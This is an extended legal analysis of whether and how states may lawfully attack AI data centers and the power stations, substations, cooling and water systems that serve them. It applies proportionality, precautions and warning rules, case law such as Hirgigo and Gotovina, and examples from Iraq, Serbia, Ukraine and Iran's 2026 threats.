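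An inexperienced officer might raise a similar defense. Gisel reports that participants in Quebec thought a lack of training could reduce the officer's own guilt without reducing the responsibility of the side that put him in charge.

The word "clearly" protects commanders from conviction in close cases. If reasonable lawyers would differ about whether the harm to the hospitals without backups was excessive, the excess is not clear, and a conviction is unlikely even if the state broke the rule. An acquittal, or a decision not to prosecute, therefore does not prove that an attack was lawful.

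The meaning of "overall" is more contested. Some writers think it lets a court consider the wider operation, including gains at another time and place. The ICRC told the states negotiating the Statute that the word did not change the existing law.

Excessive harm is also hard to prove, because a court needs to know what the attacker expected to gain, and armies usually keep that secret. In the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, the trial judges found that shelling an enemy leader's apartment had created an excessive risk to civilians. The appeals judges overturned his conviction and objected that the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made findings about the resulting damage and casualties.

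The International Criminal Court's prosecutor has also focused on what attackers expected. After Israeli forces boarded a ship bound for Gaza and killed ten civilians, the prosecutor's office argued in 2015 that the boarding was not a disproportionate attack, because the Israelis had probably expected only low-level violence and some casualties. An officer who bombs a data center could similarly say that he expected the building to be nearly empty, but that defense would be weaker if his planning file showed twelve people working the night shift.

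### Could the danger from AI count as military advantage?

A site that a state fears only because of the AI system in training there is probably a civilian object, which cannot lawfully be targeted, so the proportionality rule does not apply. Whether preventing a catastrophe counts toward the attacker's military gain matters when the site is a military objective for another reason, such as the target analysis in the invented example.

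The best argument for counting it as a military advantage comes from a debate about protecting civilians. Several Quebec participants thought that stopping an enemy attack on civilians was a military advantage. Otherwise, they said, it might be unlawful to kill a low-level fighter about to carry out an attack like that of September 11, 2001, if a few bystanders would also die. Others doubted that this gain was "military" and compared stopping such attacks to police work. Someone worried about AI could argue that if saving thousands of civilians counts, saving billions should too.

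But those participants were thinking of an enemy's violence against civilians, and a company that loses control of its model is not attacking anyone. The advantage is also hard to call concrete or direct, because it depends on several uncertain predictions, for example that nobody will stop the system once it escapes and that no other company will build the same thing a few months later.

Counting the danger as part of the military gain would also leave the rule with little effect. With a world population of about 8 billion, if an attacker put the chance of human extinction at 1 percent, a strike that removed this risk would prevent 80 million expected deaths. Even at one in a million, the figure would be 8,000, far more than the number of people in any data center. A government could then justify almost any civilian harm by citing a small probability that nobody could check. The view that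 extremely unlikely gains do not count would exclude the smallest of these probabilities, but not an attacker's honest estimate of 10 or 50 percent.

An attacker would have a stronger case if an enemy government were about to use a finished system against the attacker's forces. Preventing that would be an ordinary military advantage, whose value would depend on the evidence. If the enemy meant to use the system against civilians, the dispute in Quebec would apply directly. Even then, the number of people saved would not justify unlimited harm. Doubters in Quebec found it inconceivable to accept 3,000 to 4,000 civilian deaths to stop fighters planning another September 11.

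## May an attacker hit the power supply instead?

An attacker might stop an army's software by cutting the data center's power, without killing the technicians or burning anyone's files. In the invented case of the hall with twelve people on the night shift, this could avoid most of the expected deaths. But the attacker may hit power equipment only if it is itself a military objective, and a blackout can harm far more people than a fire in a server hall.

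### How the largest sites get their power

Some of the largest AI sites need more power than the usual grid connection and backup generators can supply, so their owners build power stations too. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computers at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, could draw 946 megawatts, more than at any other operating AI data center. By November Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 megawatts, close to the 800 or so that the city of San Diego uses on average.

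These estimates are rough, and they leave out cooling. Epoch AI usually multiplies them by 1.2 to 1.4 to get a site's peak total demand, which could exceed 1,300 megawatts for Colossus 2.

Much of that power comes from gas turbines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) explains that the company installed them just across the state line in Mississippi to get power quickly and connected a large battery facility to the main building. An attacker could therefore strike the turbines without hitting the computers.

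A cloud data center typically stores enough diesel to run its backup generators for a day or more. An AI training site may have less backup, because developers can restart an interrupted run from a saved checkpoint. In 2025 Microsoft said it could do without on-site generators and battery backup for the AI chips at its new Atlanta site because the local grid was so reliable.

Some technology companies also buy nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that the owner planned to restart. Under a contract like this, the reactor feeds the public grid and the customer's data centers draw from the same grid, perhaps far away, so destroying the reactor would not necessarily shut down any of them.

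### Why "the grid" is not a target

Schmitt writes in Just Security that Ukraine cannot conclude that Russia's energy "sector" is a military objective. The same reasoning applies to a national grid, so each of its thousands of power stations, lines and substations needs its own assessment.

A substation can contribute to military action through the data center it supplies. If an army uses software in that data center to select targets, the substation helps keep that software running, even if most of its electricity goes to homes. A substation on the other side of the country does not become a target merely because it is on the same grid as the data center.

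By the same reasoning, if a data center is a civilian object, turbines that supply only it are civilian objects too. A government that fears a private company's training run therefore cannot avoid the ban on attacking civilian objects by bombing the turbines instead of the chips.

A definite military advantage is often harder to show. If diesel generators start when the substation fails, the army's software may keep running without interruption. The attacker might still have a definite advantage if it also plans to hit the generators or can keep the grid connection down until the fuel runs out. Otherwise, the attack may do little more than cut off power to the neighbors.

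### A generator, a substation or a regional plant

Suppose a shared data center is a military objective because it hosts an army's targeting software, and the attacker can damage any one of three parts of its power supply. The table gives general expectations, since the real effects depend on the local network.

| Target | Effect on the army's software | Likely length of the outage | Expected civilian harm |
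|---|---|---|---|
| A generating plant that serves only the data center | Stops it, unless the site has another source | Days with spare units, months without | Plant workers, and people who depend on the site's civilian tenants |
| A substation shared with a town | Stops it only after the backup fails | Hours or days if engineers can reroute power, months or longer if large transformers burn | The town's homes, hospitals and water pumps lose power, many of them at once |
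| A regional power station | Often none, because other stations can supply the grid | Little or none at the data center, but perhaps years of repairs at the station | Power cuts across a region, especially if the grid has little spare capacity |

The generating plant is usually the best target for both the attacker and civilians, if the data center really depends on it. The center's civilian tenants still lose their services but keep their files, which a fire in the building might destroy.

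If a data center and a town share a substation, an attack on it may harm civilians before it affects the army. The data center has batteries and generators, while most homes and many clinics have neither. If the site can run on diesel for two days and engineers restore the grid in one, the attack blacks out the town without interrupting the software. The expected civilian harm could easily be excessive for such a small military advantage.

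A regional power station may still be a military objective for other reasons, such as supplying a naval base or a tank factory. The attacker can count any real military advantage from cutting off that supply. But it should not count the loss of the data center's computing if it expects the grid to replace the lost power.

### Iraq in 1991

The best-known attack on a country's electricity supply took place in the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition said Iraq's grid powered air defenses, command centers and weapons factories. Its planners wanted to limit lasting damage, so they told aircrews to aim at transformers and switchyards and to avoid generator halls, which take much longer to rebuild. Some crews hit the halls anyway.

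A survey commissioned by the US Air Force later found that the attacks had damaged or cut off almost 88 percent of Iraq's generating capacity. About four months after the war, Iraq was producing only a fifth to a quarter as much electricity as before.

Water and sewage plants could not run their pumps, untreated sewage flowed into rivers, and diseases such as cholera and typhoid spread. Researchers who surveyed Iraqi households later in 1991 estimated that about 47,000 more children under five died between January and August than expected. The war, the uprisings that followed and the sanctions on imports all contributed, so nobody can say how many of these children died because of the power cuts.

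After Iraq, an attacker can hardly claim that such reverberating effects are unforeseeable.

John Warden, an American colonel who helped plan the air campaign, said afterward that the damage gave the coalition long-term leverage, because Iraq would need foreign help to restore its electricity. That leverage is a political advantage, so an attacker cannot count it toward the military gain.

### Serbia in 1999

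NATO began more cautiously in Serbia. On the night of May 2, 1999, its aircraft released clouds of fine conductive fibers over power facilities, which caused short circuits but did little permanent damage. About 70 percent of the country lost power, and engineers restored most of the supply within about a day.

Later in May, NATO switched to ordinary bombs and hit transformer yards. This damage was harder to repair, and the outages interrupted the water supply in Belgrade and other cities.

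A journalist asked NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, why the alliance was cutting off electricity to most of the country if the Yugoslav army had its own generators. Shea answered that electricity also ran command and control systems. He added that if President Slobodan Milošević wanted his people to have water and power, he only had to accept NATO's conditions. Shea's first reason was a military advantage, although the army's generators would have reduced it, while his second was pressure on civilians.

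The two campaigns show that the length of an outage depends heavily on what the attacker damages. Briefly cutting a data center's power may be enough if the attacker needs the enemy's targeting software offline for one night. It would do much less against a training run, which might lose a few hours of work and then resume. To delay training for a year, an attacker would need to destroy hard-to-replace equipment, such as large transformers. If these also supplied a town, civilians there might face a long power shortage.

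### The Hirgigo power station

The leading legal decision on attacking a power station concerns the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. On May 28, 2000, two Ethiopian jets dropped seven bombs on Hirgigo, an Eritrean power station about ten kilometers from the port of Massawa. Workers had finished building the station and were testing it.

The two countries later set up the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a panel of arbitrators, to decide claims from the war. In its *Partial Award* of December 2005, a majority found that Hirgigo was a military objective and dismissed Eritrea's claim. Additional Protocol I had not applied between them as a treaty, so the commission applied the same definition as customary law.

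Ethiopia said its pilots had been aiming at anti-aircraft weapons. The commission did not accept this, partly because all seven bombs had hit the power station. It therefore had to decide whether the power station itself was a lawful target.

Eritrea argued that its forces had their own generators and that its Defense Ministry used no more than 4 percent of the country's non-military power supply. The commission answered that power stations usually qualify as military objectives because a country at war needs electricity for communications, transport and industry. It made an exception for stations that are separate from the general grid and supply only hospitals or other users with no effect on the ability to wage war.

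The port and naval base at Massawa were military objectives, and the majority reasoned that the plant supplying them with power also contributed to military action. An Eritrean official had described that plant as old and "on its last legs", and Hirgigo was going to replace it. Hirgigo therefore qualified as a military objective by its purpose, even though it was not yet fully operating.

This part of the award could help justify an attack on an unfinished power plant next to a military data center. If the plant's only planned customer is a site that runs an army's software, the attacker may not have to wait until the plant is running. But the commission's statement that power stations "usually" qualify as military objectives is too broad to replace evidence about the particular plant. If it were enough, an attacker could treat nearly every power station in the enemy's country as a target.

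### The sentence about pressure

The majority also had to find that the attack offered a definite military advantage. It thought that destroying a large power plant meant to serve a naval base would generally do so, which might have been enough to decide the case. But it also treated Hirgigo's economic importance as evidence of an advantage, because Ethiopia was trying to force Eritrea to agree to end the war. It wrote that there could be "few military advantages more evident than effective pressure to end an armed conflict".

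Schmitt, who does not count such pressure as a military advantage, says in Just Security that the commission "somewhat blurred" the line.

It would be circular to defend the commission by saying that it was discussing economic losses from attacks on *military objectives*, not on civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite military advantage, so the attacker cannot assume that status in order to count economic pressure as the advantage.

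The commission's president, Hans van Houtte, disagreed with the majority in a separate opinion. He thought Ethiopia had not shown specifically enough how Hirgigo would contribute to military action. He also noted that Ethiopia had never bombed the port or the old plant that was supplying it. He wrote that international law does not permit "bombing first and justification later". Since Ethiopia denied having planned to attack the power station, it could not have weighed the military gain against the civilian harm beforehand.

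Van Houtte's objection about the port is strong. If an attacker leaves a military data center and its existing substation alone but bombs a half-built power station that will mostly supply homes, it is hard to believe the attacker wanted to stop the computers.

Andemariam, Tesfalidet and Affa (2025), in *Critiquing the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission’s Interpretation of the Rules*, note that the decision on Hirgigo takes up only six pages. The decision is also weak authority for causing a large blackout, because Eritrea did not allege that the attack killed or injured civilians, and the majority therefore did not weigh such losses against the military advantage.

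### The warrants over Ukraine's grid

In 2024, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over missile strikes on Ukrainian power plants and substations between October 10, 2022, and March 9, 2023.

In March, *Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC* (Khan, 2024) announced the first two warrants, for Lieutenant General Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Admiral Viktor Sokolov, who commanded the Black Sea Fleet. In June the judges issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, defense minister at the time of the strikes, and General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff.

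All four face the same three charges:

- directing attacks at civilian objects, a war crime
- causing clearly excessive incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects, also a war crime
- inhumane acts, a crime against humanity, because the strikes allegedly formed a campaign against civilians under a state policy

Russia has repeatedly said that Ukraine's energy infrastructure is a legitimate military target, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Russia’s Shoigu and Gerasimov*. The ICC's *Situation in Ukraine* (2024), a press release on the June warrants, says the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes on this infrastructure were directed against civilian objects. It adds that some installations "may have qualified as military objectives", but that the expected civilian harm from attacking them would have been clearly excessive.

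A commander who hits a power station that supplies a military data center could face prosecution even if the station is a military objective. The prosecutor could argue that the station was civilian and, if that argument fails, that the attack caused clearly excessive harm.

The findings do not show that attacks on power stations are always disproportionate. The Russian campaign lasted through most of a winter and hit many installations. A single strike on a generator that serves one data center would cause much less harm. A warrant also has a far lower legal standard than a conviction, and the warrants are secret, so lawyers cannot see how the judges assessed individual plants.

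No trial has begun. The ICC's *Sergei Ivanovich Kobylash* page still listed Kobylash as at large in November 2026. Gerasimov was still chief of the General Staff in August, when Ukrainian authorities named him a suspect over a July attack on Kyiv, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *SBU names Gerasimov suspect over Russia’s largest July 2 attack on Kyiv*.

Russia is not a member of the court and is unlikely to hand over any of the four. It also retaliated in December 2025, when a Moscow court convicted nine ICC officials in their absence, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Judicial Independence Under Threat* (2026). The United States put further pressure on the ICC by imposing sanctions on it in October 2026, according to Sukhov's *US sanctions court that seeks to arrest Putin, prompts backlash* (2026).

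### Nuclear plants and dams

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I gives extra protection to dams, dikes and nuclear power stations, because an attack could release floodwater or radiation. Even if one of these is a military objective, a party to the Protocol may not attack it if the attack may cause such a release and severe civilian losses as a result. Unlike under the proportionality rule, those losses are not weighed against the military advantage.

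A nuclear power station loses this special protection only if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack on it is the only feasible way to end that support. A dam loses it only if it is used for something other than its normal function and provides the same kind of military support, which only an attack could feasibly end. Even then, the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions apply, and the attacker must take all practical precautions to avoid releasing the water or radiation.

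A contract between a nuclear plant and a cloud company would almost never satisfy these conditions. Most of the company's computing may be civilian, and its data centers can usually draw power from other plants on the grid. Even if one reactor supplied a military data center through its own cable, the attacker could probably hit the cable, a substation or the data center itself, so attacking the reactor would not be the only feasible way to stop the military work.

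Article 56 also covers other military objectives at or near a nuclear plant or dam. For example, a party to the Protocol may not attack a data center beside a reactor, even one that an army uses, if the attack may cause a dangerous release of radiation. This protection ends only if the data center regularly, significantly and directly supports military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support.

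A nuclear plant needs electricity to pump cooling water even after its reactors have shut down, and its emergency generators can fail or run out of fuel. If an attacker destroys a distant substation that supplies the pumps, Article 56 may not apply, because the substation may not count as being near the plant. The attacker would still have to consider a foreseeable release of radiation under the proportionality rule.

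Article 56 binds Russia and Ukraine but not the United States, Israel or Iran, which owe only the weaker customary duty of "particular care". If the United States carried out its threat against Iranian power plants by bombing the nuclear station at Bushehr, it would still have to show that the station was a military objective and that the expected harm was not excessive. An attack that risked releasing radiation would be very hard to justify, because the radiation could harm people in several countries.

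### Cooling equipment and water

An attacker could also stop the computers by disabling their cooling, since chips soon overheat and shut down without it. At Colossus 2, rows of air-cooled chillers and large fans stand outside the buildings, where Epoch AI can count them in satellite images. Hitting this equipment might spare the people and files inside. But the equipment is part of the data center, so attacking it would be unlawful if the data center was a civilian object.

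Some data centers evaporate water to remove heat, and some of these take the water from the public supply. An attacker may target a pumping station that also serves homes only if the station itself qualifies as a military objective, and Article 54's protection for drinking water may also apply.

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which decided the Hirgigo case, also ruled on such an attack. Ethiopia had bombed a reservoir near the Eritrean port of Assab in 1999 and 2000, saying that the loss of drinking water would weaken Eritrean forces. The commission found the attacks unlawful under customary law, even though they caused no lasting damage, because Ethiopia knew that Assab depended on the reservoir and wanted to deprive Eritrea of its drinking water.

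An attacker that wants only to overheat an army's servers has a different purpose, so the ban that Ethiopia broke might not apply. But even when a water supply directly supports military action, Article 54 forbids a party to the Protocol from attacking it if the party expects the attack to leave civilians with so little water that they will starve or have to leave their homes.

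## What must an attacker check, choose and announce before striking?

An attacker who has found a lawful target, such as a server hall or the substation that feeds it, must still take precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, prefer the less harmful of two similar targets, call off the attack if the facts change, and warn civilians. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but they have largely the same duties under customary law.

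Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) argues that this duty is broader than the others because it covers all military operations, not just attacks. On this reading, it would apply even to a military hacker who enters a cloud network only to find out where an army's software runs. If the search might crash a hospital's systems, the hacker should look for another way in.

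An attacker need only do what is "feasible" to verify the target and to choose less harmful means and methods. Britain and several other states take this to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Quéguiner, an ICRC lawyer giving his own view, adds that a state is not responsible for an honest mistake if it took all feasible precautions, but is responsible for negligence.

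### Verification comes first

The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and may not lawfully bomb it on mere suspicion. According to Quéguiner, a state must use the best means reasonably available to it and seek more information if it is in doubt, but it does not have to own advanced reconnaissance equipment.

He criticizes American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 that relied on intercepted satellite phones. Tracing a phone shows where the phone is, but someone else may be carrying it. Evidence about cloud computing can mislead in a similar way. If an intelligence service sees an army's data flowing to Amazon, it knows that the army is a customer but may not know which building processes the data.

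Before striking a data center, an attacker needs to identify the building, establish what military work it does and have good reason to think it will still be doing that work when the weapon hits. The attacker also needs to know how many people work there, who lives nearby and, as far as possible, which civilian services depend on the site. If time passes between the decision and the strike, the attacker must check again.

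Iran reportedly struck the Amazon sites to identify their role, which reverses the required order of verifying a target before attacking it. In Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt find it unclear how bombing the sites could have shown their role. Perhaps Iran could have watched for enemy systems that failed after the fires, but by then it would already have destroyed what might have been a civilian object, which is what verification is meant to prevent. If the law allowed such attacks, a state could justify striking a building because it didn't know what the building was for.

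Verification also takes time, which a fast campaign may not allow. Buzatu considers reports that AI-enabled systems helped American forces identify and prioritize about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Reviewing even 500 recommendations at 15 to 30 minutes each would have taken 125 to 250 hours of work, equal to one eight-hour shift for about 16 to 32 people. Public reports do not describe a review on that scale, though one may still have taken place. Half an hour would rarely be enough to find out who is using the servers in a cloud data center.

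### A hall, a cable or a few servers

The attacker must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it. Quéguiner gives examples from past wars. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In 1991, commanders advised pilots to attack bridges in Iraqi cities lengthwise, so bombs that missed would fall in the river and not on houses. An attacker could send a drone toward a data center from a direction that avoids nearby apartments, and time it to arrive when the fewest staff are inside.

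Most writers doubt that an army must use its most precise weapons, but Quéguiner thinks it must when this is practical. He accepts that states do not have to buy such weapons. Opponents argue that this duty would hold rich armies to a higher standard than poor ones. He answers that the duty already depends on each side's resources, because it requires only what is "feasible".

The same reasoning applies to cyber operations. A state that already has reliable access to an army's servers must consider using it before attacking a data center, but a state without access does not have to develop it first.

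| Method | Effect on the army | Effect on civilians | Main difficulty for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone or missile hits the server hall | It loses chips and any files without copies | Staff may die, and other tenants may lose servers and data | The damage is hard to confine to the army's machines |
| A strike cuts a data cable or destroys a transformer | Its work stops until engineers restore the connection or power | Services stop, but the servers and files survive | The site may have other cables or backup power |
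| A cyber operation disables the army's servers | It loses software or files until it restores them | Little harm if the effects stay on those servers | The attacker needs access and may lose it by using it |

The attacker doesn't have to choose a less harmful method if it would not achieve the military aim. In the hypothetical data hall, twelve technicians work the night shift, and a missile would stop the army's target analysis for six weeks. A cyber operation that the army could recover from by morning would be a poor substitute during a long offensive. But if the attacker only needs the software offline while its troops cross a river that night, a few hours' outage is enough, and the missile would kill twelve people unnecessarily.

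Klonowska and Schmitt discuss cyber operations and strikes on part of a building mainly in connection with the ICRC's approach, which counts damage to civilian servers inside a military objective. The American and Israeli approach does not, so it gives an attacker less reason to spare the servers. But both approaches count the technicians' lives, so the attacker should use a cyber operation if it is feasible and would bring the same advantage without killing them.

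An attacker may have good military reasons not to use a cyber operation. Once the defending army discovers how the attacker got in, it can close the gap, and the attacker may lose a valuable source of intelligence. The attacker may weigh this loss, but a vague wish to keep its methods secret should not be enough to justify twelve deaths.

A cable or transformer is a separate target from the data center, so it must be a military objective too. Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can get a "similar" military advantage from several objectives must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians and civilian objects least. Quéguiner gives the example of a telephone exchange and transmission lines far from any town. If cutting the lines would bring a similar advantage, the attacker must not attack the exchange.

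For a data center, the comparison depends on how long the outage needs to last. If the army has no other connection and the attacker needs only a short interruption, cutting a remote cable could be as useful as bombing the data hall. It would achieve much less if engineers could quickly repair the cable or if the attacker wanted to destroy scarce AI chips. A cable or transformer that also serves a town may not be the less harmful choice, since disabling it could endanger more people than a fire in the hall.

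### Calling off the attack

An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty applies to the people carrying out the attack as well as the planners. In April 1999, NATO planners began to doubt that a convoy they were bombing in Yugoslavia was purely military. According to Quéguiner, they suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes while another aircraft took a closer look at the convoy, and canceled the attack when they learned it included civilian vehicles. The same month, a NATO pilot steered a weapon into the woods after noticing a church near the target.

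A drone operator who sees a crowd of workers outside a data center may have to call off the attack. But the operator cannot see on camera that the army moved its software elsewhere an hour ago. If an intelligence officer watching the network learns this while the drone is in the air, they need a way to reach the operator. If the drone flies to fixed coordinates and nobody can recall it, the last useful check is before launch, so that check needs to be more careful.

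### When must the attacker warn civilians?

Article 57(2)(c) requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". An earlier form of this duty appears in the Lieber Code, written for the Union army in the American Civil War, which told commanders to announce a bombardment when they could, so that civilians could leave. Warning was easy in a siege, because the target was fixed. Bombers made surprise more important, and air forces in the Second World War usually attacked without warning.

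According to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, warnings have their own standard, separate from feasibility. *Warning Civilians Prior to Attack under International Law* (Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, 2011) identifies four main reasons for not giving one: surprise is important to the attack's success, a warning would endanger the attacking forces, there is no time, or civilians can't be reached. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, who have both served in the Israeli military, don't think convenience is enough. They think an attacker can withhold a warning to preserve surprise if giving it would seriously compromise the chance of success, but a smaller risk may be enough when the safety of the attacker's soldiers is at stake.

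After bombing the Serbian state broadcaster, NATO reportedly said that a warning would have endangered its pilots. An attacker using an unmanned drone cannot make that argument, but it can still argue that the defenders might move air defenses to the site and shoot the drone down. A warning a few minutes before impact would reduce that risk, but it would help the technicians only if they could get out in time.

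To be effective, a warning has to reach the right people in time and tell them enough to protect themselves. It can also come too early. Yugoslav authorities apparently received a warning about the broadcaster 11 days before the strike. Employees left the building but returned when nothing happened.

The law is less clear about how specific a warning must be. American manuals allow general warnings that don't give the place or time of an attack. Quéguiner thinks an essential public service with civilian staff almost always on site may need a more precise warning, since a government cannot shut the service down just because the enemy has called it a target. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman are more cautious about requiring further warnings, but accept that one may be necessary if a general warning leaves civilians unsure how to protect themselves.

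Quéguiner's view suits data centers better because a bank or hospital may need its servers throughout a war, so technicians cannot stay home for months after a general announcement. An attacker could instead call or message the site's control room shortly before the strike. Coalition forces in southern Iraq gave a similarly narrow warning when they told repair workers that they would attack the communications links the workers were fixing.

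### Time for staff and time for data

A dozen technicians can leave a building in minutes, but copying its data can take much longer. At 10 gigabits per second, one terabyte takes at least 13 minutes to copy, and one petabyte, a thousand times as much, takes more than nine days. With an hour's warning, a small company might save its files, but a hospital with a large archive of scans might need a week or more.

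A warning also gives the army using the data center time to respond. If its software already runs at a second site, the army can switch to that site within minutes, with or without a warning. If it has no copy, it may be able to move a terabyte of targeting software before the missile arrives, but removing and loading hundreds of servers would be much harder.

How much a warning to the staff weakens the attack therefore depends on what the attacker wants to destroy. If the target is scarce chips, ten minutes' notice makes little difference unless the defenders can use the time to stop the missile. In the Second World War, the United States gave 90 minutes' warning before it bombed the Skoda arms works in Czechoslovakia. But if the target is the army's only copy of an intelligence file, even a short warning could defeat the attack, and the circumstances may not permit one.

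An attacker may also choose to give up some military advantage to make a strike lawful. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman describe a weapons depot beneath a home. The attacker could justify attacking without warning because a warning might let the enemy remove the weapons. But if a surprise attack would cause excessive civilian deaths, the attacker might warn the residents, accept that the enemy would remove some weapons, and destroy the rest. Similarly, an attacker might warn a data center's 60 daytime staff and let the enemy save its software, because destroying the chips would still be worthwhile. The attacker must still count the people it expects to remain inside.

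The law probably does not require a warning just so tenants can save their data. The words "may affect the civilian population" could cover lost property. But an expert manual on air and missile warfare limits the duty to warn to attacks that may kill or injure civilians, and Sharvit Baruch and Neuman think this matches what states do. They found no examples of warnings before attacks that threatened only empty civilian property.

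An attacking government that considers data a civilian object might have to give a data center's tenants more time to move their data if it could do so without losing any military advantage, because the duty to minimize harm covers objects as well as people. This would rarely be possible, since the enemy army could use the extra days to move its own files and equipment.

Warning only the staff may not be enough if the attacker expects people elsewhere to die. In the version of the invented case where the hospitals have no backups, 20 to 50 patients would die because doctors had lost their records. Experts on air and missile warfare say that a warning must reach the civilians likely to be killed or injured. They were probably thinking of people near the explosion. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman do not think the attacker must warn everyone an attack might affect in some way. But if the attacker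 knows that patients depend on the site, the purpose of the rule supports warning the hospitals too, unless circumstances do not permit it.

The hospitals might need less than nine days, because lists of patients' allergies and medicines are mostly text, which they could copy or print much faster than years of scans. An hour's warning could therefore save lives even if most of the archive were destroyed.

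### Iran's target list and threat

On March 11, 2026, Tasnim published a list of about 30 sites that included Palantir's main offices in Tel Aviv, Amazon and Microsoft offices, and an Nvidia engineering center, according to Euronews (2026). Latin Times' *Iran threatens Amazon, Google and Microsoft assets in Middle East* reports that Tasnim said it had chosen the sites for their role in AI development or in coordinating cloud services. A building can have either role without being used by enemy forces.

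A list of targets can serve as a general warning, according to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol. But Tasnim's list was a poor warning for people who had to keep working, because it included the places that might be attacked but not when employees should leave or could safely return.

On March 31, the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies and threatened to attack a facility belonging to one of them for "every assassination in Iran", starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. The companies included Oracle, Google and Nvidia, but also JP Morgan, Tesla and Boeing. The Guards told employees to leave work immediately. They also told residents within one kilometer of the companies' sites to leave immediately, according to New Kerala (2026).

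IBTimes UK (2026) reports that the warning appeared to concern sites in the region but named no specific locations. A person in the Middle East who lived near an office of any of the 18 companies would have had to leave home without knowing when to return. In response to the threat, companies increased security at sites around the world, including in the United States, according to Semafor's *Jittery tech firms boost security on Iran threats* (2026).

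Two reported attacks followed. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an Iranian drone struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain on April 1, and says Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day. Amazon was not among the 18 companies threatened, so its staff got no warning from that threat. Oracle was, and its staff had about a day's notice that attacks might begin. That might have been enough for the Dubai site under the loose American standard, but probably not under Quéguiner's, because technicians cannot stay away from a data center indefinitely.

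If the sites were civilian objects, attacking them would have been unlawful even if Iran had named the building and the minute of the strike and waited until everyone had left. The manual on air and missile warfare says that an effective warning "does not make an unlawful attack lawful".

Civilians who ignore a warning remain civilians, so a technician does not become a combatant by staying to keep a hospital's servers running. In 2006 Israel's justice minister reportedly said that anyone still in southern Lebanon could be considered a Hezbollah supporter because civilians had had time to leave. Quéguiner calls this view legally untenable.

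### May an attacker target the staff?

Data center engineers are normally civilians, even when they work for a company that supplies an army. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, civilians lose their protection from direct attack only while they take "a direct part in hostilities". No treaty defines this phrase precisely, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Who are legitimate targets in modern armed conflicts* notes in discussing Palantir's employees.

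The ICRC proposed a test in Melzer (2009), *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. It is influential but not binding, and it expresses "solely" the ICRC's own views, according to JNSLP's *ICRC releases its Direct Participation in Hostilities study* (2009). A civilian's act must meet all three criteria:

- It would probably weaken one side's military operations or capacity, or else hurt people or destroy objects that the law protects.
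- There is a direct causal link between the act and that harm.
- The civilian specifically designed the act to support one party to the conflict and harm another.

The causal link is usually the hardest criterion to establish for data center staff. Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, explain that an act can satisfy it by causing the harm in one step or by being an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. The specialist who flies an armed drone remotely and the person who marks its target both take a direct part in hostilities. A scientist who designs a weapon or a worker who builds it generally does not, even if the attack would have been impossible without them.

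A technician who replaces disks and repairs cooling units is a civilian. This work keeps the army's software running, but it only maintains the army's general capacity to fight. The technician does the same work for a bank whose servers are in the next rack, so the work is not specifically designed to harm the enemy.

A cloud administrator who gives the army more computing power or restores its software after a crash is usually not taking a direct part in the fighting. But an administrator who joins a drone crew's online channel during a strike and reroutes the video feed so that the crew can keep following its target could be, because that work could be an integral part of a specific operation. An administrator who personally disables the enemy's air defense computers would be a clearer case of direct participation.

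The engineer who tunes a targeting model is the hardest case. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that an aggressive adversary might argue that refining AI models used to identify military targets is direct participation in hostilities. Under the ICRC's test, that argument is weak if the engineer improves the model's general ability to recognize tanks, because this resembles weapons research and other people will later decide when and where to use the model. The argument is much stronger if the engineer adjusts the model to find a particular convoy in current footage and sends the convoy's position to an artillery unit.

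Autonomous systems make the causal test harder to apply. Saito and colleagues describe a civilian who gives a group of AI agents a broad hacking goal and lets them choose and carry out the attacks. They argue that under the ICRC's test this would count as indirect participation, because the system makes the important decisions after the civilian has stopped acting. They find this result hard to reconcile with the test's purpose. A similar problem could arise if an engineer set up a targeting system that then selected and attacked targets without further human decisions.

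An engineer who does take a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack only temporarily. That loss does not extend to colleagues or make the office a military objective. An attacker who targets the engineer at work must still count the expected harm to everyone else in the building.

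## What must governments and cloud companies do to protect civilians in advance?

The state under attack must take precautions too. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to a conflict, "to the maximum extent feasible", to try to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take any other precautions needed to protect civilians from military operations. Customary law imposes much the same duties on Iran, Israel and the United States.

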